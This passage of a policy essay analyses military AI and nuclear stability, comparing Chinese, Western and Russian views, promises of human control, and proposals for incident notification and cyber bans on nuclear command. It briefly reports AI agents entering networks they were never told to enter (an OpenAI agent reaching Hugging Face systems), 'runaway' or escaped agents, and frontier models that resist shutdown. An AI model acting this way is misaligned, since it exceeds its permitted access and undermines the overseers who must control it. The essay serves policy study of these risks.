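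The skeptics have good evidence that less advanced AI already matters in war. In the same interview, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, said drone operators and companies in Ukraine had told him that an average pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, while a drone that uses AI to steer itself over the last stretch hits more than 80 percent of the time, after about half an hour of training. These are participants' estimates, but even half that improvement would be large. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans.

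Scharre is close to the skeptics on this point. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, he called the US-China rivalry an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, since AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defense budget. Mitre's second problem also rests on the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, for which Mitre cites an earlier book by Horowitz. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI could improve so fast that there would be no time to catch up.

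On that question, the 2025 essay is partly out of date. It listed shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory among the weaknesses that models had kept since 2022, and judged that superintelligence was probably not imminent. Models have since improved much faster than that list suggested, including the jump in hacking ability in 2026. The argument about adoption does not depend on the list, but it is weaker for software that a military can start using within days.

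Horowitz expects the greatest danger of accidents when AI progresses at an intermediate pace, because an algorithm is then impressive enough for militaries to deploy but still has serious safety problems. If progress is very fast, engineers may fix those problems sooner, and if it is very slow, militaries will see that the algorithm is not ready.

Other critics are suspicious of the people making the claims. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, sees the excitement about AGI as itself a reason for doubt, because definitions of AGI range from human-level skill to a new form of life. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, sees a lot of hype about military AI and deterrence, especially from people in the industry.

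The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, is skeptical of arms control for AI. It calls treating AI as a class of weapons to count and limit a "category error", because countries are really competing for chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is reasonable against a treaty that capped the number of AI models, but much weaker against a hotline or a rule about who may order a nuclear launch, because neither requires counting AI systems.

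The skeptics usually advise adopting AI quickly, which conflicts with the nuclear specialists' fear of creeping automation. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), reduce this conflict somewhat. They warn that states are fielding AI under a patchwork of policies, or none, while diplomats focus on restrictions that may not keep up with the technology. They want talks that also teach militaries how to use AI safely.

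### The European contribution

European researchers often study the same dangers with less interest in which superpower wins. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) documents how China is bringing AI into the management of its warships. Such evidence is useful because so much Western and Chinese writing is about American systems.

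The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) made the most direct attempt to connect new technology with talks between Europe and China. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) call discussion of these technologies and nuclear weapons "both alarmist and unspecific". They are also modest about their own work, citing the RAND strategist Alain Enthoven's reminder to a general that neither of them had ever fought a nuclear war.

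Some Western analysts trace the danger to damage limitation, their term for combining counterforce, missile defense and attacks on command systems to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. The strategy can harm stability if the state pursuing it comes to believe that a first strike would work, or if a rival thinks that state believes it would.

HCSS also surveyed 25 security experts from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. They rated the effect on stability of hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, space systems and AI in various military missions, from 1 (least) to 5 (greatest). For each technology, HCSS reports the percentage of experts who gave it a 4 or a 5.

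With 25 respondents, one person's change of mind moves a result by 4 percentage points. A bigger problem is that HCSS says the experts "ranked" the five technologies, which leaves unclear whether they could give the same score more than once. If each expert had to use every number once, each gave a 4 or a 5 to exactly two technologies, so the five percentages for a mission must average 40 however dangerous the experts think the technologies are. The survey can then show which technology worries experts most, but not how worried they are. If experts could repeat scores, a high percentage would be better evidence of how worried they are.

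Ellison and colleagues warn against treating China as a new Soviet Union. By their figures, the Soviet Union spent roughly 15 to 17 percent of its national output on the military, while China spends just under 2 percent, so the West can't expect to exhaust China in an arms race. This gives even those who distrust Beijing a practical reason to negotiate.

### Comparing Chinese and Western views

| | Common in Chinese writing | Common in Western writing | Where they agree |
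|---|---|---|---|
| What strategic stability covers | The whole relationship, including Taiwan | Incentives to strike first or build more nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts in both places use the narrow meaning |
| Mutual vulnerability | Washington should accept it | Some analysts accept it, and others want to limit damage | Neither side can rely on disarming the other |
| Whose advantage is destabilizing | America's, in surveillance, missile defense and AI | Any sudden lead, though many authors worry most about China's | Fear of a lead can do harm even if the lead is not real |
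| What loss of control means | A crisis or war that nobody can direct, and increasingly a runaway AI model | A person who defers to a machine, or a frontier model that resists shutdown | AI can fail in both ways |
| What to negotiate first | Political trust, crisis rules or exchanges about incidents | Human control, notification of incidents or rules for space | People should decide whether to use nuclear weapons |

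The two meanings of stability could cause trouble before talks begin. Horowitz's definition offers some common ground because it requires each state to see the balance as stable in intentions as well as capabilities, and a discussion of Chinese and American intentions would probably include Taiwan.

The sharpest division over vulnerability is within the West. Ellison and colleagues say that leaders, especially American ones, dislike being vulnerable, and that new technology is dangerous because they try to escape vulnerability. Liu Chong, the Chinese scholar who defended Beijing's buildup as stabilizing, would probably agree, but Lieber and Press, who want better American counterforce weapons, would not. AI makes this old argument harder to avoid. A government that accepted mutual vulnerability could promise not to use AI to hunt for its rival's launchers, but one that wanted to limit damage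 would give up one of AI's main attractions by making that promise.

Analysts see the danger in a rival's lead more easily than in their own country's. Chinese writers ask what American AI could do to China's small nuclear force. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China's armed forces adopt them faster. Both fears could be justified, because one country could lead in inventing AI and the other in using it. The CNAS study finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley. This is some evidence against the most alarming American accounts of a Chinese race to AGI.

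The meaning of "loss of control" varies more by profession than by country. Chinese military authors who fear a battlefield malfunction have more in common with Depp and Scharre than with the Chinese officials who write rules for frontier AI. Those officials share a concern with Mitre. If Washington sent frontier-model experts to a diplomatic meeting and Beijing sent nuclear officers, the two delegations could agree that losing control would be terrible while thinking of different events.

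The most promising overlap for negotiations may be in the details of human control. Answering Depp and Scharre's questions about what counts as "critical to informing" a decision would require almost the same work as the step-by-step review of nuclear operations that Sun Chenghao proposed. American and Chinese experts could start with the missile-fueling example and discuss whether software may report only detections or also inferences drawn from them. If they used invented data, neither side would have to reveal how its warning system works.

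Western proposals also differ on the first step. The Dutch team suggests beginning with space, because debris from destroyed satellites would harm everyone. It also thinks Europe should consider sending Beijing a signal by limiting AI in its own decisions about using force. Depp and Scharre also want Washington to act unilaterally, by renouncing nuclear-armed drones. Chinese writers who take the broad view of stability may think all these measures premature until political relations improve. That seems a mistake, since a rule for handling accidents is most useful when relations are bad, although China did cut off military contacts during past disputes.

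### Russian views

Russia's nuclear stockpile is about seven times the size of China's, yet Russian views get much less attention in this debate. In a 2024 CNAS study of AI's role in Russia's confrontation with the West, Samuel Bendett finds that Russian thinking about AI development is consistent with that of other major powers, which are also responding to more complex warfare and rapid technological change.

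Russian officials have sounded less attached to human control than American or Chinese ones. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat acknowledged during a UN debate on AI weapons in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." The debate was about AI weapons in general, so the remark does not show that Moscow would let a machine launch nuclear missiles.

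Russia has nevertheless kept Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass on the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre report that senior Russian officials described it as "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. One argument for the system is that it adds stability, because leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow their deaths can take longer to decide whether an alarm is real. But it also brings the risk of a mistaken launch.

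Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine lists missile defenses, precise conventional weapons and attack drones among the military dangers that deterrence must counter. Chinese analysts have similar fears about American technology, but China, unlike Russia, promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use if Moscow has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia, or if an enemy strikes sites whose loss would undermine nuclear retaliation. A November 2024 revision also allows it if Moscow has reliable data about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the Russian border.

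Neither version explains how officials would decide whether the data was reliable. A large drone attack is more common and more ambiguous than a missile attack, and AI would be useful for sorting hundreds of radar tracks at once. An error in that software could therefore matter more to Russia than to a country whose doctrine treats drones as a conventional threat.

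## What governments have promised about human control and AI incidents

Russia, whose doctrine depends heavily on "reliable data", has joined none of the promises other nuclear powers have made about human control of nuclear weapons. Those promises are short, and each covers a different part of the process from warning to launch.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

| Date | Who | What they promised or urged | Legal force |
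|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The United States, Britain and France | "Human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise, in a paper for an NPT conference |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, in Lima | A need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise, with no signed text |
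| December 2024 | The US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders | Statute, but only a statement of policy, with no penalties |
| December 2025 | The UN General Assembly | Nuclear-armed states should keep human control over command systems that use AI | Recommendation |

The 2022 promise is the broadest. It covers actions "critical" to "informing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, which could include a satellite analyst's report written long before anyone considers a launch, although the three governments have not defined "critical". The Lima promise covers only the decision itself, so a military could let software screen every warning and rank every option without breaking it, as long as a person made the final choice.

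The American law mainly concerns what happens after the president has decided. It also covers verifying that an order came from the command authorities, since a forged order could start an attack that no government chose. But Congress can repeal the law by an ordinary vote, and the president can still order a nuclear strike alone, even on bad advice from an AI system. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023, that would have denied funds for any launch without meaningful human control.

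About 115 states voted for the UN resolution, fewer than ten voted against it, and more than 40 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those that voted against it, and China abstained. Three of these opponents had themselves promised human control in 2022, so they probably objected less to the principle than to having other states define it for them.

### From Geneva to Washington

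Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls the Lima promise the only concrete understanding on AI between Washington and Beijing. The promise came six months after their first official AI talks, in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Geneva delegations were mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The official participant list, in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), suggests a smaller mismatch, since it includes China's science, industry and cyberspace agencies. Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American president changed, mainly because of how it was staffed.

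Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official AI talks, which their governments had not held for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds that gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the new dialogue began in September, during the eighth round of US-China economic and trade talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng, wanted protocols for runaway agents and for non-state actors, according to a *Hong Kong Economic Journal* report on the planned Shenzhen talks. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

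Economic officials have the advantage of meeting often, but they do not command military forces, and an officer who found a foreign AI agent in a warning network would want to reach the other country's military. The two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement announcing the agreement gave few details, and it is not clear whether the memorandum will cover AI.

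### "Super intelligence" and AI

The Washington summit ended on September 25 without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, and Beijing released its own account the next day. The table compares the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

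| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "Artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| The new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials still use "AI". Trump considers the terms equivalent and prefers the new one because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Researchers, however, reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any involved in a known incident.

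An official reading the American text literally might therefore think the channel covers nothing yet, while one reading the Chinese text literally would include a faulty image classifier. The difference matters most for narrow software, such as a program that mistakes sunlight for a missile, which could frighten a rival as much as a frontier model could. A short agreed list of examples would probably settle what the channel covers better than an argument over the name.

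The two governments also see the dialogue's political role differently. On September 28, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it integral to "constructive" strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing uses that term for its relationship with Washington as a whole. Guo also wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI. If the talks depend on the whole relationship, Beijing could suspend them over Taiwan, as it suspended military channels in 2022.

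### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day on CNBC, Bessent described an understanding between them that people should have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne reports that he also said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

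This goes beyond the Lima promise because it includes conventional war, but it is also vaguer. If "any military decisions" is meant literally, a ship's guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles would break the rule. The reference to "major" actions would probably allow them, but Bessent did not explain which actions count as major. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves forty targets a minute is involved in every decision but may have little control over them.

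Beijing's agreement to this wording is unconfirmed. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but presents human control only as something Xi urged. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they give a Chinese commander no specific rule to follow. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

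It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. The White House may have meant the Shenzhen summit itself. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Chinese account of the summit describes no such exchange.

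There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works. In September, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). A week later, the system was still described as a proposal in the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

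### What a human in the loop would prevent

A human in the loop does most against an automated launch. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance of a deliberate attack and a 15 percent chance of an uncontrolled one together exceeded a government's 20 percent threshold for striking first. Suppose the uncontrolled attack could come only from an automated launch system. If the rival promises human control, and the government thinks there is a probability v that the promise will be kept, the total becomes

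1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.15(1 − v)).

This falls below 20 percent when v exceeds about 26 percent. In this example, even a promise the other side mostly disbelieves would remove the incentive to strike.

The promise does much less to prevent human control that is only nominal. A president who has four minutes to decide and a summary written by software still counts as a human in the loop, and so does a colonel to whom the president has delegated launch authority. A country that fears losing its leaders could give more colonels that authority and still keep every promise in the first table.

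A human in the loop would not by itself have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship. People asked the chatbot the question, circulated its answer and prepared the boarding, so the operation would have met Bessent's standard. Officials canceled it because they went back to the underlying intelligence. A rule aimed at this danger would require reports to disclose when AI had contributed to a finding, and require someone to check the original evidence before using force.

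Promises of human control over decisions are also poorly suited to cases where an agent enters a network that nobody told it to enter. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so there was no decision for a person to approve. Control in such cases depends on limiting what the agent can access and quickly detecting when it exceeds those limits.

Fear of a rival's lead is a different kind of problem, because a president who attacks China out of concern that its AI may be too strong in five years has made a fully human decision.

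### Why the promise is hard to verify

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a missile base and check how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors can't verify human control this way because there is nothing comparable to count. A launch console that needs an officer's approval looks the same whether the officer considers the decision for five minutes or approves it without thinking. Engineers could also remove the approval requirement with a software update after the inspectors left.

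Access is another obstacle. To learn how software shapes a warning, an inspector would have to follow the data from the sensor to the president, which would reveal which sensors the country relies on and how an attacker might deceive them. The broad 2022 promise would require the most access and so is the hardest to check, because actions "critical to informing" a decision may take place in dozens of intelligence offices with no formal nuclear role. The narrow Lima promise is easier to check but leaves more of the danger in place.

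A military can test human control for itself by planting errors in exercises and recording how many its officers catch. If they caught all of 29 planted errors, it could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of errors of that kind under similar conditions. This would reveal far more about human control than confirming that an officer is present and has the means to intervene. But a foreign government could not tell whether the officers had known what to look for, and a country whose officers did badly would have strong reason to hide the result.

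Cryptography could help a little. A government could give its rival a digital fingerprint of its launch software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Years later, it could show the old program to inspectors, who would check that it matched the fingerprint. The fingerprint would reveal little in the meantime, but a match would not prove that the launch system had been running that program.

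For now, most leaders' reluctance to let a machine take the decision from them is probably a better guarantee of human control than their governments' promises. That reluctance is weakest in countries that fear losing their leaders early in a war, and these are also the countries whose promises rivals would most like to check.

### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

Measures that need no inspection avoid this problem. After years in which their ships had harassed each other and sometimes collided, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required ships to keep clear of one another and forbade crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also required several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, provided for reports of incidents through naval attachés, and set up yearly reviews. Neither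 navy had to give up any ships, and enforcement was fairly simple because captains could see for themselves when the other side broke a rule.

Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would apply this approach to systems without crews. For example, it could set minimum distances for drones, require a recognizable signal from any vessel operating without a human pilot, and name an office that must answer when asked whether a maneuver was intended. The American and Chinese defense ministries already have a 2014 memorandum on safe encounters between ships and aircraft, and adding rules for uncrewed vessels to it would probably be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

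One disadvantage of signaling that a vessel is uncrewed is that a rival then knows it can seize the vessel without capturing anybody. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it several days later. A rule against interference would therefore have to accompany the signal.

The agreement depends on discussing incidents openly, so it would work much less well in computer networks, where a government would first have to admit to espionage. Governments seldom admit to having been inside each other's networks at all, whereas two captains who dispute a near collision at least agree that both ships were there.

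### Reporting a loss of control

Requiring governments to notify each other of accidents is the most direct way to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could require notice when an AI agent has entered systems without authorization and its operators cannot confirm that they have stopped it.

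Early notice can be good evidence of innocence. Consider a victim who would otherwise see a 40 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If an innocent government would report it before the victim found it 60 percent of the time, and a guilty one only 10 percent of the time, an early report would lower that chance to 10 percent. The absence of a report would raise it to 60 percent. A trusted channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, but an innocent government may be silent because it does not know about the intrusion. OpenAI, for example, needed more than a week to discover what its agents had done. Governments would also depend on companies to tell them, so each would need a domestic rule requiring companies to report promptly.

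In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that the two countries have not agreed on which incidents to report or how to respond to a report. With a low reporting threshold, the few important reports may get lost among hundreds of harmless ones, while with a high one, officials may lose crucial time arguing over whether an incident meets it.

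Notifying a rival is also risky for the government that does it. A report that an agent has escaped may reveal which model a military uses, what the model can do and which flaw let it out. The rival could exploit that flaw before engineers repaired it, or might learn how to build a better cyberweapon. American officials worry about giving away a technological lead. Chinese experts who suspect that American safety proposals are meant to slow China down may see a request for details as spying.

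This is a good reason to limit the first message, but not to withhold it. The sender could give the time, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and whom to call, and explain the technical cause after engineers had fixed the flaw. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. A short message would be weaker evidence of innocence than full computer logs, so a government might have to reveal more as a crisis grew more dangerous.

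Officials also need practice. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in *China US launch AI dialogue* thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and recommends joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios. In a parallel exercise, the governments would respond separately to the same fictional incident and then compare procedures. They could begin with a case where the sender does not yet know what its agent has done, because this happened at OpenAI.

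### Keeping AI out of parts of nuclear command

Governments could also agree that AI will not perform certain steps in nuclear command. The usefulness of such a rule depends on the step.

| Step | What keeping AI out would prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying launches | Some false alarms, and attacks that exploit flaws in a trained model | Better detection, and perhaps minutes of extra time |
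| Recommending a response | Leaders' deferring to a machine's preferred option | Faster comparison of prepared plans |
| Confirming that an order is genuine | A trained model's accepting a forged order or rejecting a real one | Probably little, since codes already do this |
| Ordering or carrying out a launch | An automated nuclear war | Assured retaliation for a country that fears losing its leaders |

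The last two rows look like the easiest places to start, because secure nuclear powers would give up very little. The first row would be the hardest, and a ban there might be harmful, since a good classifier could prevent the kind of false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced.

A ban on "AI" could leave out the Soviet Perimeter system, which used fixed rules, while covering a harmless program that predicts when a radio needs repair. A rule that no software of any kind may issue a launch order would avoid both problems without requiring agreement on what AI is, but it would be as hard to verify as other promises of human control.

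### A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command

Another proposal is for nuclear powers to promise not to attack one another's NC3 systems through computer networks. This would address the fear that an intruder in those systems intends to block the order to retaliate, which human control does not address. New START set a partial precedent by forbidding each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to verify the treaty, but that obligation ended with the treaty.

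Governments would be reluctant to accept a ban on interfering with nuclear command systems, for two reasons. Intelligence agencies want to read a rival's nuclear communications, partly for warning of an attack, and the access this requires may also let them block messages. And a government that plans to limit damage in a nuclear war may want to be able to disrupt its enemy's command system. A ban on disruption alone would meet the first objection but do little to reassure a government that discovered an intruder, since the intrusion would look the same whether it was meant for reading or disruption. A ban on all intrusion would be more reassuring, but both sides would be more tempted to break it secretly.

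A ban also has to define what it protects. A government could list its nuclear networks, but the list would show an attacker what to target. If it kept the list secret, a rival's AI agents could enter a protected network without recognizing it, especially if the network also carried conventional messages. The two sides could instead name broad categories, such as missile warning and launch communications, and each could order its own agents to stop and alert an operator if they found signs of either. An agent might miss those signs, so the ban would work much better alongside a duty to notify.
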